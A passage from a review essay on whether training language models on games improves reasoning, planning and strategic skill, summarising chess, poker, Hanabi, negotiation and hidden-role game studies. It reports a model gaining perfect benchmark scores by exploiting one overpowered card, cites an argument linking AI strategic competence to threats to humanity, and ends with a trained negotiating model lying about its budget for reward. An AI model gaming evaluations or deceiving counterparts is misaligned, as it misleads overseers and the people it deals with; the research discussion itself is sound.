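Mathematics practice alone added only 2.1 points, so the imitation stage mattered. But that stage taught the model to copy stronger models' step-by-step analysis, and the study has no control in which the model imitated the same stronger models on another subject. The researchers also ran these tests with Qwen's long-reasoning mode switched off. Chess training may therefore have elicited a habit of careful work that the model already had. In the published examples, the trained model works through more steps and checks its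 answers more often.

### A law linking pretraining to reinforcement learning

Neither study varied how much chess the model saw in pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* by building chess models from scratch, in ten sizes from 5 million to 1 billion weights. The models have the same design as Qwen3 language models but a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, and their input and output consist only of chess moves.

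The models went through the same training stages as an ordinary language model. They were pretrained on human games from Lichess, drawn from a collection of 54 billion tokens. They then learned to write a reasoning trace with several possible continuations of the game before each answer. Finally, they trained on puzzles by reinforcement learning and earned a reward only if every move was right. Shen and colleagues ran this last stage from 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, using four of the ten sizes.

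They summarise the results in a formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles the model solves in one attempt after reinforcement learning, and C is the amount of computation that stage used. L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in human games it hasn't seen. f(L) is the value of R when C equals a fixed reference amount, C_ref. The slope, g, is the gain in R from each tenfold increase in C, which depends on the number of weights, N, and the number of pretraining tokens, T.

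Suppose one model has f = 40 and g = 6, and another with more pretraining has f = 50 and g = 8. With a hundredth of the reference computation, they score 40 − 12 = 28 and 50 − 16 = 34. At the reference amount, they score 40 and 50. Reinforcement learning helps both, but the gap between them grows from 6 points to 10.

Pretraining loss predicted the final score very well. The rank correlation between them, which would be −1 if a lower loss always meant a higher score, strengthened from −0.93 to −0.99 as reinforcement learning increased. Models that had seen more chess in pretraining also tended to learn faster from the same kind of practice, with a correlation of 0.84 between the number of pretraining tokens and the slope. The formula applies only while scores are rising steadily, since no model can exceed 100 percent.

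Some of the computation should still go to reinforcement learning. For the model with 20 million weights, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent as total computation grew. Starting reinforcement learning too early wasted computation, but more of it became a better use of computation once a model had learned enough.

Shen and colleagues also found that on easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5 percent probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. A correct move that rare would still appear occasionally over many attempts, so finding it isn't necessarily a new skill. In the larger models, pass@16 barely improved during reinforcement learning, and more pretraining often raised it further.

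To test whether the pattern holds outside chess, the researchers pretrained a language model with a billion weights on 200 billion tokens, 70 percent of them from mathematical text. They saved 14 versions during pretraining, the first after 10 billion tokens, and gave each the same post-training in mathematics. As with chess, a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after reinforcement learning, and versions with more pretraining improved faster.

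The mathematics check used only one model size and one pretraining run. It also can't separate knowledge of mathematics from general language ability, since both would have grown with more pretraining. A model pretrained on the same amount of non-mathematical text would help tell them apart.

### What this means for transfer from games

These results suggest why small games might help with mathematics. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model at least occasionally does. A pretrained language model can already compare cases and multiply probabilities, and Kuhn poker rewards it for doing so. In chess, these skills earn little reward if the model can't track the pieces or recognise a good position. For a deep game like chess, a model must first get that knowledge from pretraining or imitation.

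The ZebraLogic result fits this explanation. Qwen3-8B still played chess poorly but became much better at logic puzzles, so the benefit probably came from practice at orderly reasoning. Knowledge of chess has no obvious use in such puzzles, and chess lessons do not seem to help schoolchildren much with mathematics.

Skill at solving chess problems may not fully carry over even to full games of chess. *CHSM8* (2026), which describes a set of chess-playing models, reports a test of C1-4B, a language model trained to solve chess problems. In 1,000 full games against Stockfish, it drew 12 and won none, for a rating of about 1110.

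None of the three training studies tests whether a language model that plays chess well would reason better outside chess. Shen and colleagues' models can't attempt questions posed in words, and the other models never became strong players. A direct test would pretrain otherwise identical language models on different amounts of chess, then train them all on chess by reinforcement learning. If the explanation is right, chess scores should rise with the amount of chess in pretraining, but gains in logic should depend on it much less.

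### Evidence against this reading

The 2025 experiments may have made the need for prior knowledge look greater than it is. Hwang and colleagues' models had at most eight billion weights, and their main runs lasted only 150 updates, which covered each position once. At eight attempts per position, the total was 153,600 attempts. AlphaZero started from random weights and learned chess through far more play, so a model can in principle get the knowledge from the game itself. It is not yet known whether a language model could learn this way with a reasonable amount of compute.

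Knowledge can also come from outside the language model. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a language model with three billion weights to a chess network that already played at a near-superhuman level. The language model learned to read the network's internal signals. It then repeatedly analysed the positions after its best candidate moves, combined the results into an explanation, and learned to produce that explanation directly.

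Over seven rounds, the combined model's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 in fast games on Lichess. A separate measurement in *CHSM8*, over 200 games, gave 2354. Both ratings indicate far stronger play than Hwang and colleagues' models achieved. This supports the idea that chess requires knowledge, but it shows that the knowledge need not come from the language model's own pretraining.

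General-purpose models have also improved quickly. In ChessArena's 2025 games, no language model beat Maia-1100, which is rated about 1600 on Lichess. Bhaskar and colleagues estimate ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both well above that level but far below a typical grandmaster.

The newest ratings come from *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), in which 39 models played one another at ten games, including chess. Across all ten games, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 424, Claude Fable 5.2 356 and GPT-6 Astra 313. These overall ratings are only a rough guide to strength at chess, and they can't be compared with human ratings because the models played only one another. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Gemini's 111-point lead over GPT-6 Astra corresponds to an expected score of about 65 percent.

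It is unclear how much of this progress comes from better reasoning and how much from more chess in training. *Game Arena* (2026), an earlier comparison of ten models, found that they differed mainly after the opening, possibly because all of them had memorised common openings but had to work out later moves.

Plomecka and colleagues found a hint that chess still draws on something specific to the game. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating when the researchers first compared them. Claude won their match-ups at all the other strategic board games, including draughts and Four in a Row, but not at chess. If general planning ability were enough, Claude should have won at chess too, though a single pair of models is weak evidence.

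## Whether planning and strategy improve outside the trained games

Most studies of game training test models on mathematics, where the solver has no opponent, so they provide little evidence about strategy. Better evidence comes from held-out games, which the model did not play in training, and from planning tasks outside games.

After game training, a model can score nearly as well on mathematics as before and still fail completely at other games. Yuan and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B only on Kuhn poker, against a fixed opponent that played a Nash equilibrium strategy. The copy then lost every test game of noughts and crosses and Connect Four, and scored zero at Hanabi. A player choosing legal moves at random would win occasionally, so the copy was probably writing invalid moves. Its MATH-500 score fell only from 87.6 to 86.2.

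### Larger versions of the trained games

The nearest transfer is to a bigger version of the same game. Liu and colleagues tested their models on noughts and crosses on a five-by-five grid, Kuhn poker with five cards, and a trading game with eight resources instead of five. The table gives percentage win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Game | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
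|---|---|---|---|
| Three trained games, average | 18.2 | 39.1 | 47.1 |
| Five-by-five noughts and crosses | 5.5 | 17.8 | 27.3 |
| Five-card poker | 21.9 | 28.6 | 50.1 |
| Eight-resource trading | 5.5 | 8.7 | 31.0 |
| Three larger versions, average | 11.0 | 18.4 | 36.1 |

Self-play raised the average win rate by 28.9 points on the trained games and 25.1 points on the larger versions. Hongler and Emil's measure divides the second gain by the first, which gives a transfer value of 0.87. The copy that imitated a stronger model's games gained 20.9 points on the trained games and 7.4 on the larger versions, a transfer value of only 0.35.

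The untrained model often lost by making illegal moves, so some of both gains comes from learning to follow the rules. Because the imitation copy also learned the rules, the gap between the two copies is more informative than either gain alone. Imitation may have taught moves that suit a three-by-three grid but have little use on a larger one. These results are good evidence of near transfer, although the larger games have almost the same rules as the training games.

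### Harder games of the same kind

Yuan and colleagues paired each of their three training games with a harder relative:

- Connect Four, like noughts and crosses, is about making a line. Players drop pieces into a grid with seven columns and try to get four in a row. The opponent was a search program that tries out random continuations before each move.
- Leduc Hold'em is a poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting, and the dealer reveals a shared card between the rounds. The opponent played very close to a Nash equilibrium.
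- The larger version of Hanabi has three colours instead of two and five-card hands instead of three-card ones. The model plays with a copy of itself, and the maximum score is 6.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B and for copies of it that were given different game practice. The Connect Four columns give the percentage of points won against the weaker of two search programs, counting a draw as half a win.

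| Practice | Connect Four, moving first | Connect Four, moving second | Leduc, chips per game | Larger Hanabi, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9 | 4.4 | −0.66 | 0.83 |
| Noughts and crosses | 30.7 | 14.9 | −0.61 | 1.79 |
| Kuhn poker | 27.6 | 12.7 | −0.39 | 1.76 |
| Mini Hanabi | 26.8 | 5.8 | −0.57 | 2.04 |
| All three | 29.0 | 11.0 | −0.49 | 2.21 |
| SPIRAL's method | 30.9 | 8.4 | −0.79 | 0.84 |

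The clearest near transfer is from noughts and crosses to Connect Four. The model's share of the points when moving second rose from 4.4 to 14.9 percent, too large a change over 1,000 games to be chance. (The gains when moving first are small and could be chance.) Shorter answers don't explain the improvement, because a copy trained without the penalty for long responses did just as well.

The trained models were still poor players. Their opponent tried only 10 continuations per move, little more than one for each column. The model trained on all three games won about 6 percent of the points when moving first and 1 percent when moving second against a program that tried 100 continuations per move.

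Self-play mattered here too. Another copy of the model practised noughts and crosses against a fixed search program and became better at that game than the self-play copy. But at Connect Four it won only 20.4 percent of the points when moving first, less than the untrained model did.

In Leduc Hold'em, nobody can beat a Nash equilibrium strategy in the long run, so a model playing against one improves by losing fewer chips. Training on Kuhn poker reduced the average loss from 0.66 to 0.39 chips, and training on all three games reduced it to 0.49. These averages are noisy because a player can lose up to 13 chips in one game. If the standard deviation is 3 chips per game and each model played 1,000 games in each seat, the difference between two averages has a standard error of just under 0.1 chips. The improvement after Kuhn poker is then probably real, but the one after all three games is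 less certain.

The copy trained with SPIRAL's method had also practised Kuhn poker, but it lost more chips than the untrained model. So practising a small poker game does not reliably help with a bigger one.

Yuan and colleagues report improvements of up to 28.7 percent in held-out games. According to their raw results, this figure compares their model with the SPIRAL-trained copy at Leduc, on a scale from the worst result observed to the best possible. The gain over the untrained model is about 16 points on the same scale. The larger Qwen3-8B improved more, from 7 to 54, so the gain is not limited to one model.

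The models also improved a great deal at Hanabi, but most of the improvement did not require practice at cooperation. The copy that practised only noughts and crosses gained 0.95 points, about four fifths of the 1.20 points gained by the copy that practised Mini Hanabi. Yuan and colleagues suggest that noughts and crosses teaches basic skills such as planning over several turns.

A simpler explanation is that the model learned to give short, valid answers. In these tests, an invalid move in Hanabi ends the game and forfeits every point. When the researchers removed the penalty for long responses, the copy trained on noughts and crosses lost 27.3 percent of its larger Hanabi games because a response was too long, up from 14.3 percent. Its gain over the untrained model shrank by about three fifths.

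The researchers also give examples of similar reasoning in games and in conversations between models. The copy trained on noughts and crosses reasoned that it should block because it was the second player, and in a debate it reasoned that it should look for a different answer because it was on the negative side. After a hint, the Hanabi copy reasoned about what its partner wanted it to do. In a later conversation, it noted that its partner had given an answer without ending the exchange, and guessed that the partner was unsure. The researchers don't count how often the untrained model reasons like this, so the examples illustrate a possible kind of transfer but don't establish it.

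### Unfamiliar games

Liu and colleagues also tested their models on three games that are less like the ones in training. In Snake, players steer snakes around a grid, collecting apples and avoiding collisions. In Pig Dice, a player rolls a die as many times as they like to build up points, but loses that turn's points if they roll a 1. In Truth and Deception, one player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other, who asks questions and then picks a statement.

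The table gives win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash, in percent. The last column also includes the three training games.

| Model | Snake | Pig Dice | Truth and Deception | Held-out average | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.8 | 0.2 | 49.6 | 19.2 | 18.7 |
| Ordinary instruction-trained model | 25.2 | 97.6 | 75.5 | 66.1 | 57.6 |
| Trained on noughts and crosses | 28.1 | 97.6 | 79.9 | 68.5 | 52.9 |
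| Trained on Kuhn poker | 27.7 | 98.8 | 81.6 | 69.4 | 52.7 |
| Trained on negotiation | 26.4 | 98.6 | 82.8 | 69.3 | 48.6 |
| Trained on all three | 31.6 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 71.8 | 59.5 |

The rise in win rate from 0.2 to 99.8 percent at Pig Dice probably reflects learning to make legal moves. A player can only roll or stop, and luck decides much of the game, so it would be hard to lose 99.8 percent of games through bad judgement. Losing that often through invalid moves is much easier, because a game takes many turns. A model that writes each move correctly 90 percent of the time has only a 1.5 percent chance of getting through 40 moves without an error (0.9⁴⁰). At 99.9 percent accuracy, the chance is 96 percent.

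Gemini must also have been making some basic mistake, since no sensible player would lose a dice game 97.6 percent of the time to every model that could take part. The model trained on negotiation beat Gemini in 98.6 percent of games but won only 1.1 percent against the models trained on the other two games. Pig Dice accounts for nearly two thirds of the gain on the held-out games, so the average gain greatly overstates the improvement in strategy.

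Truth and Deception is more informative because most turns are ordinary conversation, so there are fewer chances to make an invalid move. The model trained on all three games won 84.0 percent of the time, up from 49.6 for the base model. But the instruction-trained model won 75.5 percent, which suggests that about three quarters of the gain could come from ordinary post-training. The game-trained model's lead over the instruction-trained one, 8.5 points here and 6.4 at Snake, is a better guide to what the games added, although the two models may differ in other ways.

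Liu and colleagues argue that each training game develops its own skill. The game a model had trained on made little difference to its results against Gemini. When the three single-game models played one another, the one trained on noughts and crosses won 56.0 percent of its games at Snake, and the one trained on negotiation won 55.8 percent at Truth and Deception. These results fit the argument, but the leads are small and only one model was trained on each game.

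Some skills did not carry over even between the training games. At Kuhn poker, the model trained on noughts and crosses beat Gemini in 24.4 percent of games, and the model trained on negotiation did so in 16.8 percent. A player making random legal moves won 31.3 percent of games.

*Stratagem* used the same three held-out games and the same opponent. Its model won 35 percent of the time at Snake, compared with 15 percent for the re-run of SPIRAL. It won 96 percent at Pig Dice, compared with 76 percent, and 80 percent at Truth and Deception, compared with 72 percent. Each model played only ten matches per game. If two models each win about half their matches, the difference between their measured win rates has a standard error of about 22 points, so chance could explain all three leads. A score of 76 percent is impossible in ten matches unless the scoring gives partial credit. *Stratagem* reports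 no result for the untrained model, so these tests can't show how much either kind of training helped.

### Planning tasks and practical work

*lmgame-Bench* (2025), which tests language models on platform, puzzle and story games, makes the most direct claim of transfer to planning. It reports that reinforcement learning on a single game improved performance on unseen games and on planning tasks outside the benchmark. The planning gain is more relevant to strategy than a gain in algebra, because planning requires choosing a sequence of actions that work together.

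But planning tasks often have no opponent, so a model can do well without learning to anticipate anyone else's response. They may also require the same careful, step-by-step work as mathematics, so testing the claim requires a control model trained on non-game problems. RAGEN, a 2025 system that Liu and colleagues discuss as related work, also trains one model over many turns without an opponent. Such experiments can test planning, but not the part of strategy that depends on other people.

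There is even less evidence about practical work. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained a model on 100 games and found no clear gain in software repair, a task with many steps. Yuan and colleagues found gains in debate and cooperation, but the participants were copies of the same model working on questions with fixed answers. None of these studies tests whether game training makes a model better at negotiating a real contract, running a business or dealing with someone whose goals differ from its own.

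### Why long plans fail

A long plan requires a model to keep track of the current situation, apply the rules correctly at every step and avoid going in circles. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested these abilities with a simple version of Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. Each map was a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. The solution was to keep moving in the same direction, so the model only had to count the moves needed and write them down.

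The researchers made 80 maps, with corridors from 5 to 100 squares long in four orientations. They tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B, all of which write out their reasoning before answering. The models did fairly well in short corridors, but their accuracy fell steadily when a solution needed more than about 25 moves. In the longest corridors, they almost always failed.

Monti and colleagues suggest that small errors build up with each step:

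chance of a correct plan ≈ (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the chance of an error at each step, and n is the number of steps. With an error rate of 2 percent, a plan has an 82 percent chance of being correct at 10 steps, 60 percent at 25, 36 percent at 50 and 13 percent at 100. Real errors don't follow the formula exactly. For example, GPT-5-mini did unexpectedly well at a length of around 50, which the researchers think may be due to memorisation.

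Most errors seemed to come from miscounting. In longer corridors, the models also tended to repeat the same reasoning until they reached the token limit. Some plans ended with the player on the goal square, which would have required walking through the box.

The researchers then gave GPT-5-mini a planning program that could solve any correctly described puzzle. Accuracy improved only modestly. The model rarely made errors in the program's formal language, but it often described the corridor incorrectly, so the program produced a plan with too few moves.

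Keeping track of a more complicated game is harder still. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four models the formal rules of 35 games and asked them to write out the full position after a move. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro got the whole position right 95.6 percent of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B 31.3 percent. Accuracy fell as the number of moves increased. If Gemini's errors on single moves were independent, it would have a 64 percent chance of getting ten moves in a row right.

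The games that researchers have used for self-play are much shorter than the plans that models struggle with. Even at the end of Liu and colleagues' training, each player made only about five moves per game. Such short games give a model no practice at following a plan over hundreds of steps. They could still help if they made each step more reliable, since reducing the error rate per step from 2 to 1 percent would raise the chance of completing 50 steps correctly from 36 to 61 percent. Testing a model on the corridor puzzles before and after self-play would be an easy way to check whether they do.

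The 25-move limit applies to three models from 2025, and to a narrow task in which a single miscount makes the whole answer wrong. Newer models do much better at at least some long games. In Slay the Spire, a single-player card game, a player makes hundreds of decisions in one run. Epoch AI's *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Ou and Chen, 2026) reports that, within months, leading models went from barely able to win to winning more than 90 percent of runs at the easiest setting. At the hardest setting, they win up to 20 percent. It is unclear whether training on other games contributed to this progress.

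Learning within a session is a separate ability. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found little evidence of it in EBR-bench, a test in which models repeatedly play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers. In an October update, Ou and Yen (2026) report that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned from the test.

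The table rates the evidence that training on games improves each skill.

| Skill tested | Distance from the training game | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Larger versions of the trained games | Very near | Good: self-play carried over much better than imitation |
| Connect Four | Near | Good for a small gain, but the models still lost most games |
| Leduc Hold'em | Near | Mixed: losses fell with one training method and rose with another |
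| Larger Hanabi | Near | Good for a higher score, weak for better cooperation |
| Snake, Truth and Deception | Moderate | Limited: small leads over an instruction-trained model |
| Pig Dice | Moderate | Very weak: the gain probably comes from making legal moves |
| Planning tasks outside games | Far | Suggestive: *lmgame-Bench* reports transfer from a single game |
| Debate and cooperation between models | Far | Limited: modest gains, partly from following the conversation better |
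| Software repair | Far | No clear gain after training on 100 games |
| Plans of more than 25 moves | Far | Not tested before and after self-play |
| Real negotiation and business decisions | Far | Not tested in these studies |

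## The argument that games could supply strategic competence indirectly

None of the studies so far shows that game training makes a language model better at negotiating a real contract or running a business. Such transfer would matter because this kind of strategy is hard to train directly. The online essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* describes real-world strategic ability as predicting people and groups accurately, persuading them and building coalitions, and making plans that last for years and adapt as circumstances change. The essay argues that AI agents will not threaten humanity's survival until they match people at these skills, and that the threat is likely to follow soon after.

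Suppose a firm enters a new market and after three years has lost money. The cause may be a bad plan, but it could also be poor execution, a rival's new product or a recession. The firm can't replay the three years with a different plan, and it rarely faces the same choice again. Reinforcement learning usually needs thousands of scored attempts, and a developer training a model on market entry would wait years for the first few.

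AI might therefore become very good at mathematics and programming long before it becomes good at strategy, which would give people time to prepare. If skill at games carries over to strategy, the delay could be much shorter. *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, another online essay, points out that high-level strategy gets little or no feedback from reality but is continuous with lower-level strategy, which is easier to train.

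The argument has five premises:

1. Games give cheap, reliable rewards.
2. Training on games produces strategic skill.
3. That skill carries over to other domains.
4. What carries over includes long-term planning among real people and institutions.
5. The effect grows with more games and more computing power.

If the first four are true, game training could produce real strategic competence. The fifth affects how much, and how soon.

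### Cheap and reliable rewards

A program can tell who won a game of poker at almost no cost. It can also score a negotiation once someone has fixed each side's limits. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model with 30 billion weights to buy products from another model. (This is a different group from the one behind SPIRAL.) The reward for a completed deal was:

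R = (B − P) ÷ |B − C|

Here B is the buyer's budget, C is the seller's cost and P is the agreed price, so the reward can be calculated without anyone judging the conversation. With a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, a price of $36 earns the buyer (50 − 36) ÷ (50 − 30) = 0.7. Failing to agree earns 0, and offering more than the budget earns −1. If the seller's cost is higher than the budget, any deal has a negative reward, so the buyer does best by walking away.

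A correct score for a whole game can still be a poor guide to what the player did well. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on six games in which players hide their roles, with a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise. In Werewolf, where the villagers try to vote out secret werewolves, the average reward peaked at 0.88 during training but ended at about 0.38. A player in such a game can reason well and still lose because its teammates vote badly.

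Rewarding one skill at a time worked better. The game program stores everyone's hidden role, so it can check whether a model has guessed the roles correctly. With this reward, one model's accuracy at identifying each player's team in Avalon, another hidden-role game, rose from about 55 to 78 percent.

Reliable rewards can therefore be easy to compute even in games of persuasion, but only if the program has a record of what the players hide. In a real takeover battle, there may never be a record of who was bluffing.

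### Strategic skill within games

A game's outcome can be a good enough training signal if the training is set up carefully. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the winners of three hidden-role games. They then used reinforcement learning, playing each starting position eight times and comparing the results so that the model got no credit for an easy start. Its win rate against Gemma-3-27B, a much larger model, rose from 33 to 57 percent after imitation and to 81 percent after reinforcement learning. On three held-out games of the same type, its win rate rose from 39 to 40 percent after imitation and to 54 percent after reinforcement learning.

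The held-out gain is uncertain. A second run with the same recipe ended at 38 percent, and ten runs with a lighter recipe averaged 46 percent. A typical gain from reinforcement learning may therefore be closer to 6 points than 14.

Some of the new skill was also rather shallow. In one game of Werewolf, three villagers repeated a teammate's speech word for word, and one of them, Shirley, repeated its complaint that others were targeting Shirley. All four then voted out a werewolf, so the copying worked as a signal for how to vote, but it probably wouldn't persuade a person.

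A more serious objection is that a model may learn the habits of its training opponent. When the model trained by He and colleagues had a secret to hide, its win rate against Gemma, its training opponent, rose from 52 to 74 percent during reinforcement learning, but its win rate against a model it had never faced stayed at 37.5 percent. Its ability to coordinate with teammates did carry over. When it was on the side looking for the hidden players, its win rate against the new opponent rose from 41 to 57 percent.

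The buyer that Liu, Chen and colleagues trained kept part of its advantage against an unfamiliar seller. Its average reward fell from 0.77 against the kind of seller it had trained with to 0.41 against GPT-5.4, but that was still more than twice what GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) similarly reports that a seller that learned to probe several buyers for the one who would pay most kept its advantage with new buyer styles and budgets.

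There is good evidence that game training can produce strategic skill in short, well-defined tasks. Specialist agents such as Straka and colleagues' Generals.io player show that self-play can also produce superhuman skill in a longer game with hidden information.

### Transfer to other domains

The mathematics gains that Liu and colleagues found after training on poker show that the benefits can extend well beyond games. *We Trained an AI on a Board Game* (Duffy, 2026) reports a result closer to practical work. Duffy's company, Good Start Labs, trained a large Qwen model on Diplomacy, a game of alliances and negotiation, and the model then did better on tests of customer support and industrial maintenance. The company has a commercial interest in this result, and showing that Diplomacy caused the gain would require a control trained on other long conversations.

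This argument is already open to doubt. Non-game reasoning gave Li and colleagues' models most of the same benefit, and *Stratagem* points out that a reward for winning also reinforces tricks that work in only one game.

In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026) measured transfer between strategic tasks directly. They trained a separate copy of a four-billion-weight Qwen model on each of six tasks, then tested every copy on all six. The table shows four of the tasks, with scores from 0 to 1. In Craigslist and Marketplace, the model haggles over a price. In Job Interview, it negotiates five issues such as salary and holiday, and in Calendar, it tries to agree on a meeting time.

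| Practice | Craigslist | Marketplace | Job Interview | Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Craigslist | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Marketplace | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Job Interview | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Calendar | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

Practice on either of the two price games, Craigslist and Marketplace, greatly improved scores on the other, but there was little sign of a general negotiating skill. Craigslist practice raised the average score on the other five tasks by 0.05, but all of that gain came from Marketplace, and the average on the remaining four fell slightly. Calendar practice roughly halved the Craigslist score.

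Defenders of the argument could reply that developers can build a game to resemble each valuable task. This would probably work for many tasks, but the argument would lose much of its interest, because developers would have to simulate each new domain first and competence would no longer come indirectly.

### From short games to long-term strategy

The fourth premise has the least evidence, since none of these studies tests it. The best reason to believe it is that short and long interactions require some of the same thinking. For example, deciding when to concede requires an estimate of what the other side wants and how long it will wait, whether the negotiation lasts ten minutes or a year.

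But games leave out a lot of what makes real strategy difficult. A poker player can't change the rules, while a firm can lobby for a new law, buy its supplier or bring in a partner. Games also come with a stated payoff, whereas a firm has to decide how much it cares about profit, market share and reliable supplies, and its managers may disagree.

SPIRAL's games also end after a few moves, while a business plan can involve thousands of decisions, many of them made by other people.

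In self-play, the opponent also has the same knowledge and habits as the player. A real opponent may act differently because they are tired, hold a grudge or have consulted a lawyer. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found that practice against a copy can make bargaining less productive. They trained one model as both buyer and seller, rewarding each side for its own profit. The model then closed fewer deals with itself than it had before training, and the two sides' combined gain fell by up to 14 percent of the amount available.

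Zero-sum rewards like those in SPIRAL's trading game make this problem worse because they penalize any deal that benefits the other side more, even though a firm would often accept such a deal.

### One negotiation, as a game and between firms

Suppose a manufacturer needs 10,000 pumps a year for three years. It would pay up to $50 per pump, and each pump costs the supplier $30. In the game version, two models exchange messages about the price of one pump, and the buyer earns the reward that Liu, Chen and colleagues used.

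In Liu, Chen and colleagues' experiment, a model trained as a buyer first learned that low opening offers lead to better prices. It then opened so low that talks often broke down, so it learned to moderate its offers. Later it went back to lower openings but used longer conversations to keep the seller interested, and about 90 percent of possible deals succeeded. For one product with a budget of $56, the trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25, and got the product for $30. The untrained model opened at $50 and soon offered the full $56.

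Balancing a better price against the risk of no deal is a real strategic skill, and a purchasing manager needs it too. But the manager must also think about what happens after the deal. If the buyer forces the price down to $34, it saves $16 per pump in the first year. The supplier makes only $4 on each one, so it may leave for a better customer, and the manufacturer might then have to pay $50 elsewhere. At a price of $40, the supplier stays:

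hard bargain: 16 + 0 + 0 = $16 saved over three years, for each pump bought per year

gentler bargain: 10 + 10 + 10 = $30

The game gives the first deal a reward of 0.8 and the second 0.5, so it would train the buyer to prefer the first, which is worth about half as much. The table goes through the negotiation step by step. The last column is a judgement, because none of these studies tests a game-trained model in a real contract negotiation.

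| Step | In the game | Between firms | Does the skill carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a limit | The program supplies a budget | Managers estimate it from forecasts and other offers | No |
| Opening | A low offer risks one deal | A low offer also risks the firm's reputation | Partly |
| Conceding | The buyer weighs price against the risk of no deal | The same, with delivery dates and quality to trade as well | Mostly |
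| Reading the other side | One conversation with one model | Past dealings, market news and several people who may disagree | Partly |
| Walking away | The reward is 0 | The result depends on finding another supplier | Partly |
| Living with the deal | The game is over | Late deliveries, disputes and renewal | No |

A longer game could include many of the missing parts, such as repeated contracts, rival suppliers and a seller that remembers how the buyer treated it. But its designer would have to guess how often real suppliers leave after a hard bargain, and the model would learn the guess. Checking that guess would require the same kind of evidence that made real strategy hard to train on, which is scarce and slow to arrive.

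### More games and more computing power

Li and colleagues' models scored higher on reasoning tests after learning to imitate play from more kinds of games, which is the best support for the fifth premise. Hua and colleagues found a similar benefit among negotiation tasks. They trained one model on all six tasks in turn, starting with Calendar. On a small set of test cases, its Calendar score rose from 0.62 to 0.76 while it trained on two games about dividing goods.

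The order of practice mattered, however. The best order averaged 0.63 across the six tasks, while two others averaged 0.58 and 0.56. Six specialists averaged 0.62, so combining the tasks produced one model that could do all six but was barely more skilful than the specialists.

More training on the same games can also make a model worse at other games. When He and colleagues extended their main run from 180 to 240 updates, the win rate rose from 81 to 86 percent on the practised games but fell from 54 to 45 percent on the held-out games. Developers can avoid this by testing on held-out games and stopping when performance on them starts to fall. They could also add new games, but none of these studies measures how real-world strategic skill changes with the number of games, so the effect of adding more can't be projected from them.

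### Whether other training would do the same

A commenter on *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* predicts that strategic competence will "largely track general model capabilities". On this view, training on mathematics, programming and computer tasks already teaches a model to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes, so games add little.

Forecasting, which is a large part of strategy, offers some support for this argument. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the best AI forecasting systems are close to the accuracy of top human forecasters on geopolitics, and most use general-purpose models with no known special training in forecasting. However, models can also be trained on real events, so games are not the only source of feedback about the world.

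Negotiation results are mixed. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71 on Hua and colleagues' six tasks, well above the 0.62 averaged by their small specialists, though its training may have included negotiation. But GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 all scored between 0.61 and 0.63, so newer models in that series did not steadily improve at negotiation. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' price game, GPT-5.4 earned 0.35 without extended reasoning and 0.40 with it, about half of what the much smaller trained buyer earned.

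These low scores may reflect the models' agreeableness more than their ability. Hua and colleagues argue that developers train assistants to be open and agreeable, which leads the assistants to reveal a user's private information and concede as soon as the other side resists. As a buyer, their small model opened below its target price in 3 percent of negotiations before training and 78 percent afterwards. A capable model may already be able to negotiate and need only a little practice, or perhaps a clear instruction, to do it.

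Laboratories' own statements don't show how important games are to them. Hua and colleagues show that Microsoft trains research models on negotiation games, with the stated aim of building agents that represent a user's interests. Duffy writes that leading laboratories are betting on board games for their next breakthrough, but Duffy is an outsider whose company trains AI on games. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 plays commercial video games, but playing them is a different aim from teaching a model business or political strategy.

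### Whether bluffing and deception carry over

A negotiator can profit from lying. In work by Liu, Chen and colleagues, a buyer with a $56 budget offered $30 and told the seller, "I can go no higher." The buyer didn't have to make false statements to be rewarded, but a lower price earned it a higher reward.

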